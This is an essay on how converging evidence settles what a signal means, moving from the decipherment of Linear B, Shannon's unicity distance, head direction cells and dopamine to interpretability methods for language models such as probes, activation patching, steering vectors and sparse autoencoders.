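3. Attempts to describe it in human terms give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself is stable.

A feature might be active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "A broken expectation" roughly describes all four, but the network might be using a more precise distinction that we have no word for.

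They support the idea with a mathematical argument. Finite descriptions are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a network has infinitely many possible states, those states can be divided into two groups in uncountably many ways, so some divisions have no finite description. A real network has finitely many states, but the number of divisions is still enormous. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ possible divisions, while an alphabet of 100 characters allows only about 10²⁰⁰ descriptions of up to 100 characters.

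We can learn little from this argument about what trained networks represent, as Pierucci and colleagues partly acknowledge. Almost all of these divisions are arbitrary and would be useless to a network. Any distinction a real network does compute has a finite description, because someone could write down the weights and the calculation. That description might be far too long to understand, but that depends on the particular network.

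The point about how researchers search is more persuasive. Many start with a human concept, such as sentiment or refusal, and then look for it in the network, so it is hardly surprising that they mostly find familiar concepts. Unfamiliar ones would be easier to notice if researchers started with stable internal structures and only then looked for a meaning.

Pierucci and colleagues leave open whether xeno-representations exist, and the third sign is weak evidence that a particular structure is one. Researchers who can count characters but have never thought of nesting could find x in every string and show that changing it affects the output, yet their descriptions of it would keep failing. All three signs would be present until someone thought of depth. The failure of every label so far may mean that no human concept fits, or that nobody has yet suggested the right one.

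Researchers can measure how much a label leaves unexplained. Suppose the label "a broken expectation" correctly predicts whether a feature is active on 70% of new inputs, while a second recording on the same inputs matches the first 98% of the time. Noise in the recordings can't account for most of the label's mistakes, so the inputs where the label fails are a good place to look for a better interpretation.

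## Where has converging evidence settled what a sign or a nerve cell stands for?

People sometimes know a lot about a structure years before they learn what it means. Linear B is a script that scribes in Crete and Greece pressed into clay more than 3,000 years ago. Scholars had sorted many of its signs before anyone could pronounce any of them.

According to the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process*, Minos Kalokairinos, who dug at Knossos on Crete in 1878, was probably the first modern excavator to find a Linear B tablet. Arthur Evans dug there from 1900, found thousands more inscriptions and recognised three different scripts among them. He thought the language of the tablets couldn't be Greek, because the objects he found at Knossos were so unlike those from the Greek mainland. His argument became much weaker in 1939, when Carl Blegen found tablets in the same script at Pylos,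 on the mainland.

### Sorting signs without reading them

Some parts of the tablets were easy to understand. Many entries ended with a number, and some had a small picture of the goods they listed. The rest was written in nearly ninety signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable.

Theodore Nash, in Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024), thinks popular accounts overlook Emmett Bennett, the student to whom Blegen gave the 600 or so tablets from the first year at Pylos. Bennett completed a study of their signs in 1947 and published a full transcription in 1951. Decipherers need such work to know which marks are versions of the same sign, and every later analysis that relied on it would share any mistake in it.

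Alice Kober, a professor at Brooklyn College, showed in articles published between 1943 and 1950 that the language written in Linear B was inflected: its words changed their endings to show their role in a sentence. Latin is inflected too, and it can illustrate why inflection helps with decipherment. Suppose scribes wrote Latin in syllable signs and left out a final *s*, as Linear B scribes did.

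| | As subject | As possessor | As recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | a-mi-cu | a-mi-ci | a-mi-co |
| Master | do-mi-nu | do-mi-ni | do-mi-no |

Someone who can't read these signs can still see that the beginning of each word stays the same and only the last sign changes. The unchanging part of "friend" ends in the consonant *c*, but a syllabic script uses a single sign for that *c* and the vowel of the ending. The last signs in the top row therefore share a consonant, and so do those in the bottom row. The last signs in each column share a vowel, because the two words have the same ending there. A reader can work this out without knowing which consonants or vowels they are, or that the language is Latin.

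Michael Ventris, an English architect, arranged the signs of Linear B in a grid, with signs that shared a consonant in the same row and signs that shared a vowel in the same column. The grid left the sounds themselves open, but it greatly reduced the number of possible readings. Suppose there are 65 signs and 65 syllables, made from 13 consonants and 5 vowels. Without a grid, one could match signs to syllables in 65! ways, or about 8 × 10⁹⁰. If the grid is right, one only has to match consonants to rows and vowels to columns, which leaves 13! × 5! ways, or about 7 × 10¹¹.

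If one sign stands for *ti*, every sign in its row begins with *t* and every sign in its column ends in *i*. Ventris guessed that some words found only on Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns, such as *ko-no-so* for Knossos. When he extended the resulting sounds along the rows and columns, Greek words began to appear elsewhere. He had long expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so he had not been looking for Greek.

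These steps support one another because each could have failed separately. Kober's patterns depended on where signs occurred, not on how they sounded. The guessed town names could have been wrong even if the grid was right, in which case the rest of the tablets should have read as nonsense.

### The tripod tablet

The best-known test of Ventris's decipherment came from a tablet he had not used. *The Pylos Ta Series and the Process of Inventorying Ritual Objects* (2023) dates the announcement of the decipherment to 1 July 1952. During that year's excavations at Pylos, Blegen's team found a tablet, now called PY Ta 641, that lists vessels with pictures beside the words.

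With Ventris's sound values, the word next to a picture of a three-legged cauldron reads *ti-ri-po-de*, recognisably the Greek for "tripods". *Linear B Tablet, known as the "Tripod Tablet" (PY Ta 641)* adds that the scribe noted one vessel with a single leg and another that fire had made unusable. The tablet also has pictures of pots with four handles, three handles and none, and the words beside them read *qe-to-ro-we* ("four-eared"), *ti-ri-jo-we* ("three-eared") and *a-no-we* ("earless").

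A rough calculation shows why this persuaded so many people. Suppose wrong values would give each sign a random one of 65 syllables. The chance of getting exactly *ti-ri-po-de* beside the tripod is then 1 in 65⁴, or about 1 in 18 million. Readers would also have accepted other words, such as one for "cauldron", and other spellings. But even with a thousand acceptable results, the chance would be only about 1 in 18,000, without counting the evidence from the pots. Assuming randomness favors the decipherment, since a real mistake might affect only a few signs, but a mistake that small would leave most of the values right.

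The pictures matter particularly because Linear B spelling is loose. The scribes wrote *tri* as *ti-ri* and left out many consonants, which the reader has to put back. A determined reader can use this freedom to find Greek where there isn't any. The pictures don't allow this freedom, because anyone can count the handles on a pot, whatever they believe about the script.

The match is worth much less as evidence if Ventris saw the tablet before he fixed his sign values. According to *PY Ta 641*, Beattie alleged in 1958 that Ventris had first seen a copy or photograph of it and then dishonestly presented the tablet as independent evidence. Blegen replied that the tablet had been locked away until late July, after Ventris had declared in June that the language was Greek, and that nobody could read it until the following year. In 1959 Beattie suggested instead that Ventris had seen a similar tablet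 and destroyed it.

Blegen's dates answer the first charge well. The second is harder to check because the supposed evidence for it no longer exists. Even if it were true, values chosen to fit one inventory of pots would still have had to make sense of hundreds of other tablets.

Scholars who agree that a word on the tablet means "tripods" can still disagree about why somebody was counting them. *The Pylos Ta Series* notes that scholars have been discussing the purpose of the thirteen tablets in this group for seventy years.

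### How much text is enough?

Codebreakers have a formula for how much text they need to rule out every wrong solution. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave an example using a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He enciphered text beginning with "creas", from the word "increases", and calculated how probable each of the 26 possible readings was as more letters arrived. The table shows four of these readings.

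| Reading | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAS | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1 |
| PERNF | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0 |
| LANJB | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| TIVRJ | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The correct reading became the most probable one only at the fifth letter. Someone who had to choose after four letters would have picked "pern", which occurs in words such as "supernatural".

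The general rule follows from counting the wrong keys that happen to give sensible text. Let H be the *key entropy*, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to specify the key. There are then 2^H equally likely keys. Let D be the *redundancy* of the language, a measure of how much its rules and habits restrict what can come next. A random string of N letters has a chance of about 2^(−DN) of being sensible text. The expected number of wrong keys that pass is therefore about

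2^H × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H − DN).

This falls to 1 when N = H/D, which Shannon called the *unicity distance*.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. The letters can be matched in any order, so there are 26! possible keys and H is about 88.4 bits. In *Theoretical Security*, Pommerening takes the redundancy of English to be 3.2 bits per letter and divides 88.4 by 3.2 to get about 27.6 letters. The formula predicts about 22 million wrong keys that give sensible text for a 20-letter message, and 0.005 for a 30-letter message. Many of the 22 million give the same reading because they differ only in letters that the message doesn't contain.

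The formula is approximate. For the Caesar cipher it gives 4.7/3.2, or about 1.5 letters, but Shannon's example needed five. For the substitution cipher, Shannon made several corrections and arrived at about 27 letters. He reported that in practice it was usually easy to find several solutions with 20 letters, while there was nearly always just one with 30.

Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge disputed solutions. A solution is trustworthy if the text is considerably longer than this distance, and highly suspicious if the text is about as long or shorter. He was thinking of cases such as the ciphers that some readers claimed to find in Shakespeare's plays, where the method of solution was so complicated, or the text so short, that the solver might have read the message into the text.

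The same calculation shows how much Ventris gained from his grid. In the earlier illustration, the key entropy is about 302 bits without the grid and 39 bits with it. If each sign carried 2 bits of redundancy, the grid would reduce the unicity distance from 151 signs to about 20. If loose spelling removed half of that redundancy, the distance with the grid would be 39 signs. The tablets from Pylos contained far more text. But Shannon assumed that the codebreaker knows which language the text is in, and Ventris didn't know this. Choosing among a thousand known languages would add only 10 bits to the key. If the language had left no other trace, however, nobody could have recognized sensible text in it, and the formula would not have applied.

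### Dennett's crossword and McCarthy's prisoner

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used codebreaking to answer Quine's claim that there may be no fact about which translation is correct. In extracts collected in *Intuition Pumps quotes by Daniel Dennett* (2013), he proposes a "cryptographer's maxim" that someone who has found one solution to a puzzle has found the only one. He grants exceptions, and *On the nature of purpose* quotes his example of a crossword with two complete solutions, where nothing settles which is correct. The crossword took a lot of effort to compose. Dennett asks how much harder it would be to make two equally good versions of Google Translate, covering everything people have ever said, that disagreed with each other.

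John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had made much the same argument in a letter to Dennett. McCarthy (1986) calls it "the argument from cryptography" and cites Shannon. Philosophers like to imagine a chemistry book that is also a novel in another language. McCarthy thought such a book was about as likely as a philosopher dying because all the air happened to rush away from his nose. In his view, real examples of double meaning are rare and occur when a problem has some symmetry or when only a minor detail is left open.

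He also gave Dennett two messages that each have a second solution under a simple substitution cipher, and left him to find it. One is the French sentence "Le prisonnier est mort, il n'a rien dit" ("The prisoner is dead, he said nothing"). The letter *m* occurs only once in it and *f* doesn't occur at all, so someone deciphering the message could equally read *fort* in place of *mort*, which gives "The prisoner is strong, he said nothing".

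The sentence has 30 letters, slightly more than the unicity distance for English, and the two readings agree on 29 of them. So a solution can be almost entirely right but wrong about whether a man is alive. More text in the same cipher would probably settle which reading is right, because *m* would soon turn up in a word where *f* makes no sense. Similarly, a researcher may be confident of an interpretation as a whole but have very little evidence about one part of it, if the cases that test that part are rare.

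Unicity distance also helps to explain why Putnam's rock seemed to run every program. In Putnam's argument, an interpreter can freely label each new physical state A or B. Each state therefore adds one bit to the key, while the program's sequence supplies only one bit to check it against, so a longer history never provides more checks than choices. Ventris had to give a sign the same value each time it appeared, so his key did not grow with the text.

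A short key doesn't always make a cipher solvable. Shannon showed that if all letters in a language were equally likely and independent of one another, no amount of text would solve a substitution cipher, because every key would give an equally plausible message. For a similar reason, more tosses don't identify the coin-counting machine's starting opinion.

Dennett accepts that two interpretations could tie, but he thinks the possibility is negligible in practice, because an interpretation also has to fit people's bodies, surroundings and histories. When two interpretations seem to tie, more facts of the same ordinary kind usually decide between them. If a tie survived every test, he says, no deeper fact would make either interpretation the right one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him as accepting Quine's indeterminacy in principle. So he disagrees with Quine mostly about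 how often we should expect to find it, and Linear B is a good example in support of his view.

### Cells that track which way the head points

Neuroscientists can observe what an animal is doing while its cells fire, although they have no known language to check their interpretations against. Certain cells in a rat's brain, called *head direction cells*, fire most when the rat's head points in one direction, wherever the rat is in the room. One cell might fire most when the head points north and another when it points north-east, and together the cells cover every direction.

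A standard formal model places the cells on an imaginary ring. Each cell excites its near neighbours and inhibits the others, so activity dies out everywhere except in a single patch. A signal about turning pushes the patch round the ring:

new position = old position + gain × turning signal,

where positions are angles and 360° counts as 0°. If the gain is right, the patch moves 90° round the ring when the rat turns 90°. Without a turning signal it stays where it is, which gives the circuit a memory.

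The model contains an angle but doesn't specify what that angle measures. The same equation could describe the hour hand of a clock. Several angles that matter to a rat would also fit: the direction of its head, its direction of travel, and the angle between its nose and a landmark. All three can change together when the rat runs and turns.

They can be told apart in the right situations. In the table, the landmark is a card one metre due north of the rat's starting point. Angles are measured clockwise from 0°, which is north for the two directions and straight ahead for the card.

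| Situation | Head direction | Direction of travel | Angle to the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks north from the start, facing north | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Backs away from the start, facing north | 0° | 180° | 0° |
| Walks north from a point one metre east of the start, facing north | 0° | 0° | 315° |
| Walks north from the start with its head turned east | 90° | 0° | 270° |

A cell that prefers north and encodes head direction should fire in the first three situations and stop in the last. A cell that encodes travel should stop only when the rat backs away. Head direction cells fire as the head direction column predicts, which rules out both rival explanations, even though each would also have fit the cells' firing on an ordinary forward run from the starting point.

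The cells keep their preferred directions for a while in the dark, so they can't simply be responding to what the rat sees. The directions gradually drift, as expected if the circuit were adding up turns and accumulating small errors. If an experimenter moves a prominent card round the wall while the rat is away, the preferred directions usually move with it, all by about the same amount. Their movement with the card rules out a magnetic compass, and the shared shift fits the ring model, in which the patch can only move as a whole.

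After the card has moved, the cells' firing is wrong if it stands for direction relative to the room, but correct if it stands for direction relative to the card. As with the electric outlet that looks like a face, we can't tell from the firing alone which interpretation is right.

An analyst can also look for a loop in the cells' activity before using any data on the rat's heading. The firing rates of 50 cells at one moment can be treated as a single point in a space with 50 dimensions. If the cells together encode one angle and nothing else, the points from many moments should lie along a closed loop. The analyst can find the loop, use distance along it as an angle, and only then compare that angle with a film of the rat's head. A probe trained on head direction might succeed because the analyst supplied the headings in training. This method avoids that problem because the analyst finds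 the loop without them.

The loop has no marked starting point, and the analyst doesn't know which direction around it corresponds to a clockwise turn. One observation fixes the starting point, and another normally fixes the direction. Each later observation is then a test. If, for example, a match means agreement to within 10°, an unrelated angle would pass one test with probability 20/360, or 1 in 18, and ten in a row with probability of about 1 in 3.6 trillion. These odds require observations far enough apart in time, because a heading that was right a moment ago will still be nearly right now. If the rat only walked forwards, its direction of travel would give the same ten matches, so the analyst still needs the situations in the table.

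### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

The meaning of dopamine signals is less settled. Dopamine is a chemical that certain cells deep in the brain release to influence other cells. When an animal unexpectedly gets juice, many of these cells fire a short burst. Once the animal has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire the burst when the light comes on and respond little to the juice itself. If the light comes on but no juice follows, the cells fire less than usual around when the juice was due.

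This resembles a quantity from the theory of learning called *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here V is the amount of future reward the animal expects in a given situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. δ is positive when things turn out better than expected. The animal corrects its expectation by adding αδ to V(now), where α sets how fast it learns.

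For example, let γ be 1, α be 0.5 and the juice be worth 1, and suppose the animal can't predict when the light will come on. On the first trial the animal doesn't yet expect juice after the light, so δ is 0 at the light and 1 at the juice. The expectation at the light then rises to 0.5, so on the second trial δ is 0.5 at both the light and the juice. On the third trial it is 0.75 at the light and 0.25 at the juice. After many trials it is almost 1 at the light and almost 0 at the juice. If the juice then fails to arrive, δ is about −1.

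Dopamine cells could instead stand for reward itself, or for surprise of any kind. The three interpretations predict different responses when the juice is due.

| Event | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Juice after a familiar light | No change | Rise | No change |
| No juice after a familiar light | Fall | No change | Rise |

Only the last row separates all three interpretations, and the fall in firing there is strong evidence against two of them. But an animal could have learned that the light goes with juice without using errors, so psychologists also use an older design called *blocking*.

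An animal first learns that a light predicts juice. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and gives the same juice as before. If animals learned simply from things occurring together, they would come to expect juice after the tone too, but if they learn from prediction errors they shouldn't, because the light already predicts the juice and leaves no error. Animals usually learn little about the tone, and dopamine cells in monkeys respond weakly to a cue added this way.

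Researchers can also create the missing signal using *optogenetics*, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light so that a flash can make them fire. When they made dopamine cells fire as rats received the expected reward, the rats learned about the added cue after all. This is evidence that the brain uses the signal for learning, which no recording could have provided. But the flash may have worked like an extra reward, making the reward larger than expected and causing learning through an ordinary prediction error elsewhere in the brain. The result is therefore stronger evidence that dopamine can drive learning than it is of what the natural signal stands for.

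Some neuroscientists now argue that dopamine instead helps an animal work back from an important event to its likely causes, but others dispute this. To show why the disagreement is hard to settle, the table compares the chance that a reward follows a cue with the chance that a cue came before a reward. Its numbers are invented.

| Experiment | Reward after a cue | Reward in an equal period without a cue | Cue before a reward |
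|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cues, 80 of them rewarded | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, plus 120 rewards spread over 300 periods without a cue | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 200 cues, 80 of them rewarded | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

If the response to the cue weakens when the experimenter adds rewards without cues, both the backward-looking account and the prediction-error account can explain it. The backward-looking account can point to the chance that a cue came before a reward, which falls from 1 to 0.4. The chance of reward after a cue stays at 0.8, but a prediction error is a difference from what the animal expected just before. If the animal has learned to expect some reward even without a cue, the cue improves its prospects by only 0.4 instead of 0.8, so the prediction error at the cue falls too. The result counts against the prediction-error account only if the animal learns nothing about the periods between cues.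 That is an extra assumption about which situations the animal tells apart, and it isn't part of the formula for δ.

Adding unrewarded cues can't distinguish a forward learner from every kind of backward learner. It halves the chance of reward after a cue (the forward chance) and leaves the backward chance at 1, so an animal that kept only the backward chance should respond to the cue as before. But an animal that also tracked how common cues and rewards are could use Bayes' theorem to work out the forward chance: 1 × 80/200 = 0.4. Its response would fall exactly as a forward learner's would.

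Once both accounts are complete enough to explain good predictions, they may agree about how the animal should respond after learning, but they still require it to track different things while it learns. Researchers can therefore learn more by comparing how quickly the response should change under each account, choosing the spacing of cues and rewards in advance so that the two predictions differ.

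## What lines of evidence does a neural network offer?

In an artificial network, unlike in a rat, researchers can record every activation, rerun the same input with one internal variable changed, and retrain the whole network from a different random start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews many methods that rely on these capabilities. Each method can support an interpretation but can also give a positive result when the interpretation is false.

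Most of the examples below come from language models, which split text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. For each token, each layer computes an activation, a list of several thousand numbers. A *direction* is another list of the same length. Adding a direction to an activation shifts the activation's numbers in fixed proportions. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

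### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe, researchers run the network on texts labelled for some property, record the activations at one layer and train a small model to predict the labels from those activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the property can be read from that layer, though the network may not use it.

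A linear probe's success on the texts used to train it shows almost nothing. An activation in Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat model contains 4,096 numbers. With that many numbers, a probe can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 activations into two groups, even if the labels are random.

Even success on new texts can come from the probe and not the network. Researchers check for this with a *control task*. Suppose they want to know whether a layer encodes that a word is a noun. They toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary and give the word that label wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised them word by word. If a large probe scores 97% on nouns and 92% on the coin tosses, memorisation could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 60% would be better evidence, although its score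 on nouns is lower. (These figures are invented.)

A control task can't detect when a probe has found a different property that correlates with the labelled one. In the bracket network, x tracks depth, but a simple probe for position would still succeed on strings of opening brackets without memorising anything.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers test whether a network uses an activation by replacing it and checking whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common replacements. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs. *Interchange ablation*, which many researchers call *activation patching*, uses the activation from a different input.

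The choice of replacement affects what a result means. In the bracket network, setting x to 0 doesn't remove the information about depth, because 0 is also the correct value when no brackets are open. Replacing x with its average, which might be 1.3, could make later layers respond oddly, because that value never occurs on a real string. Patching avoids both problems by inserting a value that does occur. If the network's task is to label depth, inserting the x from `(()` should make it output 1.

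Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain but replaced one module's activation with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. When they did this in the first block of layers, the network answered "vacuum cleaner", and the *logit* for that answer, its score before conversion to a probability, rose from 0.002 to 7.753. Patching the same kind of module in the second or third block also changed the answer. This shows that these early modules carry information that matters for telling the two sounds apart, but not what that information is, because vacuum cleaners and rain differ in pitch, rhythm and much else, and the patch transferred all of these differences at once.

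Patching every component of a large network takes a long time, so researchers often use an approximation, *attribution patching*. If M is the output measure, a the activation on the original input and a′ the activation on the other input, the estimated change is

ΔM ≈ (slope of M at a) × (a′ − a),

summed over all the numbers in the activation. Two ordinary runs and one calculation of slopes cover every component. But the estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line. Suppose M is 0 until a number passes 1 and then rises with it. At 0.5 the slope is 0, so attribution patching predicts no effect, yet patching in a 3 would raise M by 2.

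### Which claims can an intervention support?

A successful patch shows that a component is enough to change the output, but the component may not be necessary. Suppose a network refuses a request if either of two components detects danger. Switching on either one produces a refusal, but if only one is removed, the network still refuses dangerous requests.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", on which each kind of question needs stronger evidence than the one before. The table adapts the paper's example of a model that refuses harmful requests.

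| Evidence | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | We can predict refusals from this layer's activations | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it will also work on new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual about one case | On this prompt, which the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The same change would work on other prompts |

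A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change to one activation, whereas a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. So if the change is fully specified, the counterfactual question of what it would do has a definite answer. Joshi and colleagues point out that deciding what should stay fixed is harder. If a change meant to affect refusal also makes the model more polite, a second run can't show what changing refusal alone would have done.

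Different interpretations of a direction in a network's activations can predict the same results. For example, if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no analysis of those texts can show which of them the direction represents.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. That doesn't mean half of the findings are wrong. One of the verbs they flag is "encodes", which they treat as a potentially counterfactual claim. If a researcher uses it to mean only that a property can be read from the network's internal states, a good probe is enough evidence.

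### Steering along a direction

*Steering* adds a direction to an activation while the network runs:

new activation = old activation + α × direction,

where α sets the strength. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes a model refuse more often, the direction affects refusal. Barez and colleagues regard this as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of how the model decides to refuse, because the added direction may change several things at once or act by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

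Researchers commonly calculate the direction as a *mean difference*, the average activation with the property minus the average without it. One dataset in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) includes a question that offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun appended the impatient answer and recorded the activation, did the same with the patient answer, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The average of these differences over many questions is the direction for impatience.

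Braun calculated a steering direction for each of 36 traits and attitudes in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 250 questions to calculate each direction and 500 others to test it. Steering succeeded if it raised the logit of the answer that showed the trait relative to the logit of the other answer. It did so on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% across traits.

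Braun also calculated the directions from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align, from 1 if they are the same to 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The directions from different prompts had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet none of the prompts clearly produced better steering. Two nearly perpendicular directions can therefore steer about equally well, so steering successfully with one is weak evidence that it is *the* direction in which the model encodes the trait.

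Steering worked best for traits whose individual differences pointed roughly the same way. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average of all the differences for the most steerable traits, and more than four times as long for the least steerable, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If all the differences for a trait had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering direction of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. Braun concludes that steering fails when no single direction represents the behaviour well.

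That is plausible, but the answer format could also explain some of the disagreement. The two activations in a pair differ in the answer letter as well as in the trait. If the impatient answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, the letter's effect cancels in the average but not in the individual differences. Adding instructions to the prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but steering didn't clearly improve. Agreement may therefore indicate that a trait is steerable without causing it to be.

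Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) report the same main findings in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The two works share an author and an approach, so they are best counted as one line of evidence. The exact failure rates may differ in newer models.

### Do probing and steering favour the same directions?

Researchers often find a direction with a probe and then test it by steering. This test is imperfect because the direction that best detects a property may differ from the one that best changes it.

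An example with two numbers shows why. Suppose the first number in an activation is the concept (0 or 1) plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second number from the first removes the noise, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first number, so the mean difference is (1, 0). If later layers use only the first number, the part of a push along the probe's direction that changes the second number has no effect on them.

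Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole series of directions between these two extremes. They used the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

rescaled so that w has length 1. Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ records how the numbers vary together among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, while a large λ gives almost exactly the mean difference.

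The table applies the formula to the two-number example, with bell-shaped noise of variance 1. Detection is the chance that an example with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the change in the first number after a push of length 1.

| λ | Direction before rescaling | Detection | Change in the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
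| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 10 | (11, −1) | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

If later layers subtracted the second number from the first, as the best probe does, a push along (1, −1) would have the larger effect, 1.41 compared with 1. So comparing the effects of pushes along different directions can give some information about how later layers use an activation.

Sadeghi and Becker tested two concepts, the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews, in the models LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. Pushing harder along a direction usually has more effect on everything, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

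The best probes detected the concepts with a score of 0.96 to 0.98, whereas the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. When the researchers also varied the layer, the same ordering held in 59 of 60 cases.

For truthfulness, the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% as much steering effect as the mean difference. For sentiment, the two had about equal effects, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. However, that advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

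So failing to steer with a probe's direction is weak evidence against the probe's interpretation until someone has also tried the mean difference. The study only covers directions from one formula, and researchers usually train their probes by other methods, so the percentages may not apply to those probes. The two-number example shows that the basic problem can arise with those methods too.

Success with both methods can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe and the steering direction usually come from the same labelled examples and so share any fault in the labels. Suppose the impatient answer had been B in every one of Braun's questions. A probe for "impatience" could then succeed by detecting the letter B, and steering along the mean difference would make the model choose B more often. On new questions in the same format, both methods would seem to confirm that the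 direction represents impatience, though swapping the order of the answers would reveal the fault. As with the instruments discussed earlier, a shared fault like this can remove most of the second result's value.

Steering also needs a control, because a push in almost any direction can change an uncertain answer. In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards replying "I don't know" to factual questions. Steering raised the share of these replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma on questions where the models had given wrong answers that they rarely repeated when asked again. A random direction with the same effect on neutral text raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the chosen direction.

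On another set of questions, the same steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the models' errors, while the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Each model had first answered these questions wrongly but got them right in at least one of five further attempts. The results are not clear evidence that the steering helped the models retrieve facts, because the sets contained only 33 to 71 questions and the differences could easily be chance.

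### Reading the weights

Researchers can sometimes predict what an internal variable does from the network's weights, without running the network on any text. Barez and colleagues mention an account that treats certain layers as a kind of lookup table. A neuron's incoming weights determine which pattern activates it, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the activation. Multiplying the outgoing weights by those of the model's output layer gives a score for every token. If "bridge", "span" and "Golden" score highest, the neuron directly makes those tokens more likely.

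Evidence from a neuron's weights doesn't depend on which texts someone chose or labelled, so it avoids the main fault that probes and steering share. But it covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, which later layers may strengthen or cancel. The neuron may also be active so rarely that its weights have little effect in practice.

The *logit lens* applies a model's output layer to the activations of earlier layers, to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues note that the method becomes less reliable in the middle layers, because they organise information differently from the last layer. A recognisable word from a middle layer may therefore be an accident of decoding it with an output layer suited to the last one.

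Even complete knowledge of the weights wouldn't supply an interpretation, any more than the bracket network's rule did.

### Sparse autoencoders and automatic labels

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to separate them. Cirillo and colleagues describe how it turns an activation a into a longer list of *features* f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

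f = max(0, E·a + b)

â = D·f + c.

E, D, b and c are numbers that the autoencoder learns. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the features).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises active features, which pushes the autoencoder towards using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will then match one concept. Each column of D gives the direction of one feature.

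The penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose a model encodes deception and formal language along perpendicular directions of length 1, and many texts are both deceptive and formal. With separate features, the autoencoder represents such a text with two values of 1, for a penalty of 2. With a single feature of length 1 halfway between the two directions, it uses one value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.4. Both versions rebuild the activation perfectly, so training favours a feature for formal deception even though the model represents the two concepts separately. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a small reconstruction error and few active features don't show that an autoencoder has recovered the model's own concepts.

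Researchers usually label a feature by giving a language model the passages that activate the feature most and having the model write the label. *Case Study*, an undated web page that assesses the evidence for such features, calls it circular to check the label on those same passages. The label describes what the passages have in common, so it will fit them whether or not it fits the feature.

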